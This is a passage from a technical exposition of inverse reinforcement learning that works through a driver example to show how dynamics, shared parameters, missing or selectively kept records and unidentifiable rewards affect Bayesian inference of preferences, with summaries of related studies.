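Suppose drivers with θ = 1 are on time on the short road with probability 0.6, and drivers with θ = 4, who go faster, with probability 0.9. Q(short) is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 for θ = 1 and 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for θ = 4. The driver who minds lateness more now values the short road more, because driving faster makes that driver less likely to be late. With β = 2, P(short) is 0.599 for θ = 1 and 0.731 for θ = 4.

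For four short trips and one long one, the policy term is 0.0516 for θ = 1 and 0.0768 for θ = 4, which alone would give θ = 4 a posterior of 0.598. The full likelihood gives a different figure for each set of arrivals:

| On time, out of four | Transition term, θ = 1 | Transition term, θ = 4 | Posterior for θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1296 | 0.6561 | 0.883 |
| 3 | 0.0864 | 0.0729 | 0.557 |
| 2 | 0.0576 | 0.0081 | 0.173 |
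| 1 | 0.0384 | 0.0009 | 0.034 |
| 0 | 0.0256 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |

Each punctual arrival multiplies the odds of θ = 4 by 1.5, and each late one divides them by 4. One late arrival therefore slightly outweighs three punctual ones, so the usual record lowers the posterior from 0.598 to 0.557.

Late arrivals also favoured θ = 1 when the observer did not know the road, but only by changing how the observer interpreted the driver's choices. Here they are direct evidence about θ. Even if the long road were closed and the driver had no choice, four punctual trips by the short road would raise the posterior for θ = 4 from 0.5 to 0.835.

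### Splitting the derivative

An observer who lets θ take any value needs to know how the likelihood changes with it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so if the initial-state term does not contain θ, the derivative has two parts:

d/dθ log P(D|θ) = Σₜ d/dθ log π(aₜ|sₜ;θ) + Σₜ d/dθ log T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;θ)

For the Boltzmann formula with soft Q-values, each entry in the policy part is

d/dθ log π(a|s;θ) = β · [ dQ(s,a)/dθ − Σₐ' π(a'|s) · dQ(s,a')/dθ ]

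A change in θ thus affects the choice probabilities only if it changes the value of the chosen action by more or less than the average. The derivative of the Q-value splits further:

dQ(s,a)/dθ = Σₛ' T · dR/dθ + Σₛ' dT/dθ · [ R + γ · V(s') ] + γ · Σₛ' T · dV(s')/dθ

The first sum is the change in the reward. The second is the change in planning that occurs because different outcomes become likely. The third carries both changes back from later decisions. Herman and colleagues derive the same split, but they use separate parameters for the reward and the dynamics, so some of the sums are always zero. With a shared parameter, all of the sums can be nonzero.

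Wei and colleagues point out that when the reward and dynamics have separate parameters, changing either one can have the same effect on the policy part of the likelihood. Without some restriction, an observer therefore cannot tell a high reward from falsely optimistic dynamics. A shared parameter is one such restriction, because the same value determines both the reward and the dynamics.

For the driver, take the link φ = 0.5 + 0.1θ for θ between 0 and 5, which gives 0.6 at θ = 1 and 0.9 at θ = 4. No decision follows the arrival, so

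dQ(short)/dθ = −(1−φ) + 0.1 · (1+θ)

The first part comes from the reward and the second from planning. Multiplying each by β · [4 − 5 · P(short)] gives its contribution to the derivative of the log-likelihood. The arrivals contribute 0.1 · [3/φ − 1/(1−φ)].

| | Policy part, through reward | Policy part, through planning | Transition part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 1 | −0.805 | 0.403 | 0.250 | −0.15 |
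| θ = 4 | −0.069 | 0.345 | −0.667 | −0.39 |

As θ increases, the value of the short road falls until θ = 2, because the extra dislike of lateness outweighs the extra speed, and then rises as the extra speed becomes more important. Drivers with different θ can therefore value the road equally. Drivers with θ = 1 and θ = 3 both value it at 0.2, so their choices at this fork cannot distinguish them. Their arrivals provide evidence about θ because φ is 0.6 for θ = 1 and 0.8 for θ = 3. If 16 of 20 short trips are punctual, the likelihood ratio is 6.2 to 1 in favour of θ = 3.

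The same reversal gives the likelihood two peaks, a lower one near θ = 0.2 and a higher one near 3.7. Gradient ascent from θ = 1 would stop at the lower peak. An observer who computes the whole posterior would find both.

### Shared parameters and correlated priors

An earlier example had people who hate being late living near good roads. That is a correlation in the prior, and the transition term did not cancel there either. For any θ, the observer has to compute

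P(D|θ) = ρ(s₀) · ∫ A(θ,φ) · B(φ) · P(φ|θ) dφ

where A is the policy term and B the transition term. A shared parameter is the extreme case in which P(φ|θ) puts all its weight on g(θ). A milder correlation spreads the weight over several values of φ, but as long as the weights depend on θ, the transition term usually affects the posterior.

Arrivals can reveal more about the driver when the reward and the dynamics share a parameter than when they have separate parameters that are correlated in the prior. In the earlier example, φ was 0.8 with probability 0.9 if θ = 4 and probability 0.5 if θ = 1, and otherwise φ was 0.5. Enough arrivals would show which value φ had, and further arrivals would then reveal nothing more about the driver. All the arrivals together could at most multiply the odds of θ = 4 by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 or divide them by 0.5/0.1 = 5. Since the driver in that example planned with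 a fixed belief of 0.8, the posterior for θ = 4 would stay between 0.072 and 0.411 however many arrivals the observer counted. With a shared parameter there is no such limit, because every arrival depends on the driver's own speed.

They also require different measurements. A test car can be used to measure φ if φ is a property of the road, but if φ depends on the driver's speed, the test car's arrivals reflect the speed of whoever drives it. If the driver stops minding lateness, a shared parameter implies slower driving and more late arrivals, while a correlation between people and roads implies no change in the road.

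In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, the conditional independence assumption usually rules out an unrecorded trait of this kind. For example, a worker's unrecorded talent would violate it if talent made training more enjoyable and promotion more likely.

One remedy is to treat the trait as a permanent type k and average over the types:

P(D) = Σₖ P(k) · ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ πₖ(aₜ|sₜ) · ∏ₜ Tₖ(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

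Both products must stay inside the sum over types, because a person has the same type when they choose and when the outcome occurs. Averaging the choice probabilities and the outcome probabilities over types separately, then multiplying the two averages, would lose the connection between choices and outcomes that the types were meant to capture. The driver example has this form, with θ = 1 and θ = 4 as the types.

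### Traits that change only the belief

Suppose instead that drivers who hate being late merely believe that their speed helps. They expect to be on time with probability 0.9, the others expect 0.6, and the true φ is the same for everyone. The choices have the same probabilities as before, but the transition term now cancels, as it did for mistaken drivers whose beliefs were unrelated to the road. The posterior for θ = 4 is therefore 0.598 regardless of the observed arrivals.

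Inverse rational control has this structure. It assumes that an animal acts as well as it can given a model of the world that may be wrong, and infers that model and the reward together. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu and colleagues, 2020) did this for a discrete set of actions, and *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) applied the approach to a foraging task in which past rewards matter. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) extended it to continuous movement.

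In their notation, θ holds everything internal to the animal, including its subjective reward, its assumed dynamics and the noise in its senses, while φ holds the true physics, which the experimenter knows. The logarithm of the likelihood is then a sum over time steps of four terms:

- log T(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁;φ), for the true movement of the world;
- log O(oₜ|sₜ;θ), for what the animal sees;
- log p(bₜ|bₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁,oₜ;θ), for how it updates its belief b;
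- log π(aₜ|bₜ;θ), for what it does.

The first term does not contain θ, so Kwon and colleagues drop it. They also drop the third, because the old belief and the latest observation fully determine the new belief. Nobody can record what the animal sees or believes, so the algorithm simulates its observations and beliefs many times and averages over the results.

They tested the method on a task called "catching fireflies". A target flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual landscape, and the agent has to stop close to it. There are no landmarks, so the agent judges its progress from the motion of the ground's texture. From 500 trajectories of about 5 to 15 steps each, the method closely recovered the parameters of a simulated agent. That agent planned the way the method assumes, so the result does not show how well the method would work on a real animal.

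Dropping the first term is reasonable in virtual reality, where the researchers program the physics. It would be a mistake if θ also included the unsteadiness of an animal's legs, and that unsteadiness affected where the animal ended up.

### Noise in human movement

The noise in human muscles grows with the force they produce, so a person who pushes harder also misses by more. Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics of the Human Sensorimotor System*, build this into the dynamics:

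xₜ₊₁ = A·xₜ + B·uₜ + V·ξₜ + Σᵢ εₜⁱ · Cᵢ·uₜ

Here x is the state of the limb, u the control signal, and ξ and ε are random. The matrices A and B describe how the limb moves and responds to control, V scales the ordinary noise, and the Cᵢ scale the noise that grows with u. The person minimises a quadratic cost that penalises effort and missing the target.

A one-step version shows why this noise matters for inferring preferences. A person aims at a target at distance 1 by choosing u, and the movement ends at u · (1 + kε), where ε has mean 0 and variance 1. With an effort cost of r·u², the expected cost is

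(u − 1)² + k²·u² + r·u²

and the best choice is u = 1 / (1 + k² + r). Noise and effort enter this choice only through their sum. Someone with perfect control and an effort cost of 0.25 aims at 0.8, and so does someone who doesn't mind effort at all but has k = 0.5. The first person lands at 0.8 every time, while the second person's landing points have a standard deviation of 0.4. An observer who looked only at the average would take the second person's clumsiness for laziness.

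Whether k counts as a shared parameter depends on how the observer writes the reward. A reward R(s,a) that averages over outcomes contains both r and k², so k is shared because it also sets the scatter. With R(s,a,s'), k appears only in the dynamics. The likelihood is the same either way. But if tiredness raised both r and k, a single tiredness parameter would be shared however the observer wrote the reward.

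Schultheis and colleagues treat the noise as known and infer only the costs, so theirs is not strictly a shared parameter. Their likelihood still has the reward parameter in the probability of the recorded states,

p(x₁,…,x_T|θ) = p(x₁|θ) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ₊₁|x₁,…,xₜ,θ)

because the record omits the control signals and θ can only show itself through the movement. On simulated reaching movements, the root mean squared error of the inferred costs, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.027. It rose to 1.766 when the method ignored the noise that grows with control, and was still 0.702 when the simpler model had ordinary noise of the right average size. They also fitted the model to a monkey's reaching movements, and simulations with the inferred costs looked much like the real ones. Nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so this supports the model's predictions but cannot confirm the costs themselves.

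*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) lets θ include parameters of the costs, the dynamics and the person's beliefs, and infers them together. The paper tests this on several tasks, each with 100 simulated sets of parameters and 50 trajectories per set. In a reaching task with four unknowns (effort cost, cost of final speed, motor noise and sensory noise), the median relative error was 0.11, compared with 0.93 for a method based on maximum causal entropy. In a navigation task the errors were 0.31 and 1.99. The comparison favours the new method because only that method had a model of the senses, and the model was correct.

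The most telling test uses an agent that sees its own position well only near a lamp. It first walks to the lamp, purely to find out where it is, and then to its target. The causal entropy method, which could not represent this uncertainty, inferred that the agent preferred the lit part of the room. The new method correctly attributed the detour to the agent's poor view of its position away from the lamp.

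*Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (Straub, Niehues and colleagues, 2024) is the closest of these studies to the driver's problem. It takes a Bayesian approach to modelling people who throw, slide or push something towards a target. The noise parameter σᵣ affects both where they aim and where the object lands. If the person knows the target's distance s exactly and the loss is the squared miss, the model implies an aim of s · exp(−1.5·σᵣ²). Someone with σᵣ = 0.2 should aim about 6 per cent short, because longer throws scatter more in this model.

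A tendency to fall short can have other causes, such as a particular dislike of overshooting or a prior belief that targets are usually close. In simulations, the posterior could not easily separate these two causes. It separated them better when the targets' visibility varied between trials, because a prior belief matters more when the person sees poorly, while the cost function does not change with visibility.

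They then compared seven cost functions on human data. For one person throwing bean bags at targets 0.9 to 3.4 metres away, a cost function that treats overshooting and undershooting differently fitted slightly better than the others. For one person sliding a virtual puck, the data could not distinguish between the cost functions. For one person reproducing a force, the inferred prior belief changed greatly with the assumed cost function. Knowing how outcomes scatter helps to identify the noise, but it may not be enough to identify the person's cost function or prior belief.

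*Study on Human-Variability-Respecting Optimal Control Affecting Human Interaction Experience* (2024) applies such estimates to a controller that shares a movement task with a person. Researchers first identify the person's costs and noise from recorded trajectories. They can then set the controller either to preserve the person's natural variability or to reduce it.

### Luck that looks like preference

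The table of arrivals shows how strongly the posterior depends on the link g. Four late trips lowered the posterior for θ = 4 from 0.598 to 0.006, although the driver's choices were the same. If a week of unannounced roadworks caused the delays, the observer has wrongly inferred that the driver is indifferent to lateness.

A first test is to compare the posterior from the policy term alone with the one from the full likelihood. For three punctual trips the two are 0.598 and 0.557, so the conclusion hardly depends on the arrivals. For four late trips they are far apart, and the observer should check how probable the arrivals are. Given the choices alone, four late trips in a row have a probability of only 0.010, and even a driver with θ = 1 would have such a week about once in 39.

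Allowing for other causes of lateness makes the result much less extreme. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of week-long roadworks that make any driver late nine times out of ten, and that the driver does not know about them in advance. The probability of four late trips is then 0.0571 for θ = 1 and 0.0329 for θ = 4, and the posterior for θ = 4 is 0.462 instead of 0.006.

The test can miss a wrong link when the choices and the arrivals mislead in the same direction. Suppose speed makes no difference and every driver who takes the short road arrives on time with probability 0.9. A driver with θ = 1 takes it on 20 of 25 trips and is on time for 18 of those, close to the average for such a driver. An observer who believes in the link gives θ = 4 a posterior probability of 0.880 from the policy term and 0.999 from the full likelihood. Both favor the wrong θ, and the policy term is not an independent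 check on the link because the observer uses the link to compute the Q-values.

If the observer removes the link, estimates φ from the arrivals as 18/20 = 0.9 for either kind of driver, and recomputes the policy term, the posterior for θ = 4 is 0.442. Nearly all the apparent certainty therefore came from the link. The link may still be correct, since a fast driver would also be on time nine times out of ten, but the observer needs evidence for it from elsewhere.

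Several drivers on the same road can provide that evidence. The observer can ask them how much they mind being late and check whether those who mind more arrive on time more often. The observer can learn more by also recording their speeds, which makes it possible to test separately the two assumptions behind the link: that drivers who mind more go faster, and that going faster gets them there on time.

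## When actions or states are missing from the record

In the last section, arrivals were direct evidence about θ because the driver's speed affected them. If the record omits the driver's choices, arrivals can also be evidence about θ when the driver does not affect the traffic. Let φ again be a fixed property of the road, equal to 0.8 and known to both the driver and the observer. Suppose the driver's employer records only whether the driver was late. The long road never makes anyone late, so the observer cannot tell an on-time trip on the short road from a trip on the long road.

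When the record has states but no actions, the likelihood has to add up all the actions that could have led from each state to the next:

P(s₀,…,sₙ|θ,φ) = ρ(s₀) · ∏ₜ Σₐ π(a|sₜ;θ,φ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,a;φ)

In a complete record, the transition probability was a common factor. Here it differs between actions, so it cannot be factored out of the sum, and the observer has to keep it even when φ is known. For the driver, P(late) = 0.2 · P(short), which is 0.154 if θ = 1 and 0.1 if θ = 4. If one trip in five is late, the likelihood is 0.154 · 0.846⁴ = 0.0788 for θ = 1 and 0.1 · 0.9⁴ = 0.0656 for θ = 4. The posterior for θ = 1 is then 0.546, compared with 0.721 when the choices are recorded.

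| Late trips out of five | Posterior for θ = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.424 |
| 1 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.663 |
| 3 | 0.763 |

Each late trip multiplies the odds of θ = 1 by 1.54, because it shows that the driver took the short road. Each trip that is not late multiplies them by 0.94.

How much information the observer loses depends on the dynamics. If the employer also noted when the driver arrived by the long road, they could tell the choice from every arrival. Each sum would then have only one nonzero term, and the posterior would return to 0.721. If the long road also made people late one day in five, P(late) would be 0.2 for any θ, so the record would contain no evidence about θ.

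An observer who does not know φ can learn only the product (1−φ) · P(short) from how often a driver is late. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) studies records without actions from several demonstrators in the same environment. For each demonstrator, the observer can measure only the average of the actions' transition probabilities, weighted by that demonstrator's policy. The paper aims to recover both the policies and the dynamics, assuming that the observer knows the number of actions and that demonstrators differ only in how often they choose each one. Even then, the observer cannot know which action is which. Comparing drivers does not determine φ in the road example. If one driver is late on 15.4 per cent of trips and another on 10 per cent, the first takes the short road 1.54 times as often, but φ could be 0.8 or 0.5.

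### Hidden states and expectation-maximisation

When states are missing too, each gap affects the steps on either side of it, and the sum runs over whole paths. Write Y for the recorded part of a trajectory and Z for one way of filling the gaps:

P(Y|θ,φ) = Σ_Z P(Y,Z|θ,φ)

Every term in this sum is a full likelihood with its own transition probabilities. A common way to find the best θ is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating the missing data and fitting the reward. In the example of the driver whose choices are missing, suppose that 3 of 25 trips were late and that θ can take any value.

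1. Start from a guess, such as θ = 4, for which P(short) = 0.5.
2. Work out how probable each completion is under this guess. The three late trips were certainly short. Each of the other 22 was short with probability 0.8 · 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.444, so the expected number of short trips is 12.8.
3. Fit θ as if the record contained that many short trips. The new P(short) is 0.511 and the new θ is 3.89.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until θ stops changing.

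The procedure converges slowly to P(short) = 0.6 and θ = 2.99, which predict exactly 3 late trips in 25. After ten rounds P(short) is 0.567, and near the end each round closes about 9 per cent of the remaining gap. That percentage is also the share of the information about P(short) that is left when the employer records only lateness, so the observer needs about eleven times as many trips for the same precision.

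Bogert (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Applications*, describes a version of EM that he developed with Prashant Doshi and others for robots whose view of the expert is partly blocked. It replaces the expected number of short trips with the expected value of each reward feature fₖ:

f̂ₖ = Σ_Y P̃(Y) · Σ_Z P(Z|Y;θ) · Σ₍ₛ,ₐ₎ fₖ(s,a)

P̃(Y) is Y's share of the record, and the last sum is over every state and action in the completed trajectory. The fitting step then uses the trajectory model from the section on action models, so it has the same problem with chance outcomes. The method can also stop at a local optimum, so Bogert runs it from several starting points and keeps the solution with the highest entropy.

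In one simulation, a drone watches a fugitive on a grid where foliage hides the last column, including the square the fugitive is trying to reach. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL failed because the goal never appeared in its data. EM did about as well as an earlier method that matches features only in visible states. That method needs the same squares to be hidden in every trajectory, whereas EM also works when the drone moves and its view changes.

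In an experiment with a real robot, Bogert hid an action instead. A person sorted 24 balls into two bins by colour. Half were soft clay, representing ripe fruit, and half were hard ping-pong balls. Motion capture recorded where the hand went but not how firmly it gripped. The only clue was that gentle grips took slightly longer on average, though the durations of gentle and firm grips overlapped considerably. Duration is therefore evidence about the grip, like lateness in the driver example, but the observer can use it only if it knows how each grip affects the time taken. A robot arm then sorted the balls using the reward inferred by each method.

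| Method | Balls damaged | Balls dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL, steps with hidden actions removed | 11 | 1 |
| Features matched in visible states only | 5 | 3 |
| EM | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum entropy IRL, given the true grips | 0 | 1 |

The first method never learned that some balls needed care, so it used the robot's default firm grip. The second learned to handle one type of clay ball gently but not the other. It also handled one type of hard ball gently, which made drops more likely. With only 24 balls per method, the small differences in drops mean little, but the difference between damaging 11 of the 12 clay balls and damaging none is clear.

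The number of possible completions grows exponentially with the length of the gap. With four hidden squares and four actions, three missing steps already allow 16³ = 4,096 of them. Bogert therefore also uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one missing item at a time given its neighbours. It draws a missing state in proportion to

T(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁) · π(aₜ|sₜ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ)

Two of the three factors are transition probabilities, so the known dynamics do much of the work of filling the gap.

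Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, sum over the hidden parts within a Bayesian model. They account for perception errors by multiplying in the probability of what the observer saw given the expert's true state and action. In the driver example, if a camera misreads the road one time in ten and shows four short trips and one long one, the posterior probability of θ = 1 is 0.704 instead of 0.721. Suresh and Doshi search for the single most probable reward and do not compute a posterior. They report that their method was much faster and more accurate than EM on a small grid, and that it taught a robot to sort onions.

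### Experts who cannot see the state

So far only the observer has had an incomplete view. Often the expert cannot see the state either, and has to act on a belief b, a probability for each possible state. After an action a and an observation o, an expert who knows the dynamics updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) · Σₛ T(s'|s,a) · b(s)

where O is the probability of the observation in the new state. This differs from a false belief about the dynamics, because the expert here knows how the world works but not which state it is in.

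Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, extended IRL to such experts. They assume that the observer knows T and O and has a record of the expert's actions and observations. The observer can then reconstruct every belief and treat it as the state. Choi and Kim look for rewards under which the expert's policy outperforms alternatives, and do not use a likelihood. But the same reconstruction gives one:

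P(actions, observations|θ) = ∏ₜ π(aₜ|bₜ;θ) · P(oₜ₊₁|bₜ,aₜ)

The second factor does not contain θ, so it cancels, and the clean split returns.

Suppose a jam still blocks the short road one morning in five, and the driver hears a radio report that is right nine times in ten. The driver's probability that the road is clear is then 0.973 after a report of a clear road and 0.308 after a report of a jam. Over five mornings, the radio reports a clear road four times and a jam once. If the driver takes the long road only on the morning of the jam report, the posterior probability that θ = 1 is 0.430. If the driver instead takes the short road that morning and the long road on one of the others, the posterior probability is 0.976, even though both records contain four short trips and one long one.

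If the reports are missing, the observer has to sum over their possible values, and the arrivals again affect the posterior. Given the choices alone, the posterior probability of θ = 1 is 0.566. It rises to 0.784 when the observer also knows that three of the short trips were punctual and one was late, because a late trip suggests that the driver set off despite a warning.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with information that the expert used but nobody recorded. The paper represents everything missing from a trajectory with one fixed hidden factor, so it doesn't have to model how the missing information changes from step to step. This loses no information for the driver's one-decision trips, since the factor can be that morning's report, but it would be an approximation for a longer journey with several reports.

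Choi and Kim's simplest test shows why the model has to include the agent's belief. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and points to the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening a door after one sound is worth 8.5 − 15 = −6.5 on average, but after two sounds that agree it is worth about 6.7. An observer who assumed that the agent knew where the tiger was could explain the listening only by inferring that the agent was rewarded for it. From 2,000 sampled trajectories, two of Choi and Kim's three algorithms found rewards whose best policy earned 1.93, the same as the expert's, and the third reached 1.79. However, planning over beliefs takes a lot of computation, and accounted for about 79 per cent of the computing time across their problems.

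### Inference from a single state

Even a single observed state can contain evidence about the reward. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that enters a room where a person has been living and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor. If the person had not cared about vases, they would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer, without being told, that it should walk around the vase.

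The likelihood of the observed state s₀ adds up every past of n steps that could have led to it:

P(s₀|θ,φ) = Σ ρ(s₋ₙ) · ∏ₜ πₜ(aₜ|sₜ;θ,φ) · T(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ;φ)

The sum is over all earlier states and actions. A computer does not have to list them, because it can work forwards and calculate the probability of each state at one step from the probabilities at the step before:

pₜ₊₁(s') = Σₛ Σₐ pₜ(s) · πₜ(a|s;θ,φ) · T(s'|s,a;φ)

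The person's policy uses soft Q-values. Shah and colleagues then find the most probable θ by gradient ascent, weighting each possible past's contribution to the gradient by its probability given s₀.

Here the evidence depends on the dynamics. An intact vase is informative only because careless walking breaks vases and broken vases do not mend themselves. For the driver, suppose a noticeboard lists everyone who has ever been late, the driver does not care about the list, and the driver's name is not on it after 20 trips. The probability of this is 0.846²⁰ = 0.036 for θ = 1 and 0.9²⁰ = 0.122 for θ = 4, so θ = 4 has a posterior probability of 0.774. If the short road were punctual 95 per cent of the time, the posterior would be only 0.511, because even a driver who didn't mind being late would often stay off the list.

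The observer also needs to know how long the expert has been acting. With 5 trips instead of 20, the posterior probability of θ = 4 is 0.576, and with 100 it is 0.998. Shah and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their algorithm, which stayed uncertain about the reward when it assumed too short a past. When it assumed too long a past, it still learned what to avoid but underestimated what the person was trying to achieve. Two apples in a basket suggest that a person wants apples if the person had little time to pick them, but not if the person had 100 steps.

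In tests on small grids, the algorithm combined the inferred reward with an incomplete instruction. The robot avoided the vase, harvested apples without being told to, and replaced the battery in a toy train. Two simpler approaches, which penalise changes to the room or the loss of future options, did not harvest the apples and did not deliver the battery when the instruction didn't mention the train. The new algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, because the vase would then be intact whatever the person wanted. Giving every starting position equal probability fixed this, because from some of those positions the person would have had to walk around the vase.

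These tests used known dynamics and hand-written features. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) replaced both with learned models that simulate a person's actions backwards from the observed state. They reproduced a specific skill of a simulated robot from a single state. Both methods can detect only preferences that people have acted on. Shah and colleagues point out that the algorithm would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people did not put it there.

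### Records kept because they succeeded

Archives of demonstrations often leave out the failures. *SIME* (2025), a method for robots that improve by practising, keeps only the successful portions of trials in difficult situations. This selection is sensible for imitation, but anyone inferring a reward from the data has to correct for it.

Let K(τ) be the probability that the archive keeps trajectory τ. The definition of conditional probability gives

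P(τ|kept,θ,φ) = P(τ|θ,φ) · K(τ) / P(kept|θ,φ)

P(kept|θ,φ) = Σ_τ' P(τ'|θ,φ) · K(τ')

K(τ), the probability that the archive keeps trajectory τ, is the same for every θ and cancels from the posterior. The denominator is the total probability that the archive keeps a trajectory, averaged over everything the expert could have produced under θ, including trajectories the archive would have discarded. It depends on θ whenever some values of θ are more likely than others to produce a trajectory that the archive keeps. The correction is to divide the likelihood of each kept trajectory by this total probability.

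Suppose an archive discards late trips, and its five remaining trips are four short and one long. The probability that a trip is kept is 0.846 for θ = 1 and 0.9 for θ = 4. If we ignore the discarding, the posterior probability of θ = 1 is 0.721, as before. Dividing the two likelihoods by 0.846⁵ and 0.9⁵ respectively raises it to 0.779. The archive discards only short trips, so the driver must have taken the short road more often than the surviving trips show. This correction also brings the transition probabilities back into the likelihood, through the denominator, even though the record of each kept trip is complete.

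Counting arrivals in this archive would also give φ̂ = 1, which leaves the posterior at 0.5, as it did in the two-step method.

Selecting records by the choice itself can remove all the evidence about θ. If the archive keeps only short trips, P(kept) equals P(short), so after the correction every recorded choice has probability 1 for any θ and the posterior stays at 0.5. An observer who mistook five such trips for a complete record would calculate a posterior of 0.896.

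The correction is unnecessary if P(kept) is the same for all candidates, for example if the archive keeps trips by coin toss, or if the observer knows how many trips were discarded and why, because those trips can then go into the likelihood directly. If the archive of punctual trips had discarded exactly one trip, that trip would have been late. A late trip has probability 0.154 for θ = 1 and 0.1 for θ = 4, and including it gives a posterior of 0.799.

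*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) infers which states or actions an expert avoids, and requires someone to isolate the successful, constraint-respecting demonstrations first. It uses the trajectory model, in which a constraint gives forbidden trajectories probability zero and rescales the rest. Discarding forbidden trajectories from an unconstrained expert's record would have the same effect, so under this model no number of demonstrations can distinguish an expert who obeys the constraint from one who ignores it but whose violations were deleted.

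If a teacher picks the demonstrations, K also depends on θ, so it no longer cancels from the numerator. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) changes the likelihood for this case. Standard Bayesian IRL rates several rewards equally if the demonstration is optimal under all of them, but the changed likelihood is higher for those under which the demonstration is also informative, which narrows the posterior.

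### Rubin's conditions

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, gave two conditions under which a Bayesian observer can ignore the reason for a gap in the record. The first is that the data are missing at random, meaning that, given the recorded values, the probability of the gaps that occurred does not depend on the missing values. The second is that the parameter of the process that causes the gaps is "distinct" from θ, which includes the two having independent priors.

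Write M for the pattern of gaps and ξ for the parameter behind it. With φ known, the probability of the recorded data and the gaps is

P(Y,M|θ,ξ) = Σ_Z P(Y,Z|θ) · P(M|Y,Z,ξ)

If the data are missing at random, the last factor does not depend on Z and can leave the sum:

P(Y,M|θ,ξ) = P(M|Y,ξ) · P(Y|θ)

If ξ is also independent of θ under the prior, the first factor is the same for every candidate θ and cancels, just as the transition term did for complete records. The observer still has to sum over the missing values to obtain P(Y|θ). Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) warn that later work has used "missing at random" inconsistently, causing confusion about when the reason for the gaps can be ignored.

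The records of the employer who never notes the road meet both conditions, because the gaps are the same whatever the driver does, and the posterior of 0.546 needs no adjustment. Records from a camera that covers only the short road do not meet them. Suppose the camera records the driver on four mornings out of five, and the observer knows that the driver also made the trip on the fifth. An observer who treated the fifth choice as missing at random would sum over both roads, obtain a factor of 1, and give θ = 1 a posterior of 0.848. But the driver must have taken the long road on the fifth morning, because the camera did not record the trip, and including that choice brings the posterior back to 0.721.

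The fugitive under the trees is a similar case, since whether the drone sees the fugitive depends on where the fugitive is. Bogert's sum accounts for this by filling each gap only with squares that the foliage hides. If it included visible squares, it would give weight to paths on which the drone would have seen the fugitive. The archive of punctual trips fails Rubin's first condition too, because it discards trips for being late and keeps no record of their lateness.

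## Checking what the demonstrations can determine

Even with a complete record and a correct likelihood, several rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well. In that case, recording more trips lets us determine this set of rewards more precisely, but not which one is the driver's.

This is because a policy supplies far too few numbers to determine all the unknowns. In each state the probabilities of the actions add up to 1, so a policy supplies |S|(|A|−1) separate numbers, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. The unknowns are |S||A| rewards, |S||A|(|S|−1) transition probabilities and a discount factor, for a total of 1 + |S|²|A|. With two states and two actions, the observer has 2 numbers for 9 unknowns. Rawat and Rust, who make this comparison, count the unknowns slightly differently and would get 11.

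The observer can estimate the transition probabilities from recorded next states if the expert's beliefs about them are accurate, and many studies simply assume a discount factor. Even then, the reward has |S| more free parameters than the policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that for an expert with soft Q-values, these extra parameters correspond to a free choice of value for each state. Whatever values the observer chooses, exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy.

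### Rewards that fit equally well

An observer who has found one reward that fits can construct the others. Let h be any function of the state, and define

R_h(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) · h(s') − h(s)

Suppose that the change lowers every Q-value in state s by h(s). The value of each next state then falls by h(s'), and the right-hand side of the Bellman equation becomes

R_h(s,a) + γ · Σₛ' T(s'|s,a) · [V(s') − h(s')] = Q(s,a) − h(s)

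because the terms in h(s') cancel. The lowered Q-values therefore solve the equation for R_h. All actions in a state lose the same amount, so the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same. The argument works for optimal and soft Q-values alike, and the change is known as potential-based shaping.

The formula for R_h contains the dynamics T, so two rewards that are equivalent on one road network may not be on another. Suppose the driver spends each day in town or at the coast, and each morning either stays or drives to the other place. Both actions always succeed, γ = 0.9 and β = 2. Setting h to 0 in town and 1 at the coast turns a driver who cares about nothing into one with definite tastes:

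| Action | Reward R | Reward R_h |
|---|---|---|
| stay in town | 0 | 0 |
| drive to the coast | 0 | 0.9 |
| stay at the coast | 0 | −0.1 |
| drive to town | 0 | −1 |

Under R_h, driving to the coast is worth 0.9 today but leads to a loss of 1 tomorrow, which discounting reduces to 0.9. Both drivers therefore choose each action with probability 0.5.

After a landslide, half of all attempts to reach the coast fail and leave the driver in town. The indifferent driver still sets out with probability 0.5. The other driver earns 0.9 for setting out and now avoids the later loss half the time, so that driver's probability of setting out rises to 0.650. Nobody could have learned of this difference from records made before the landslide.

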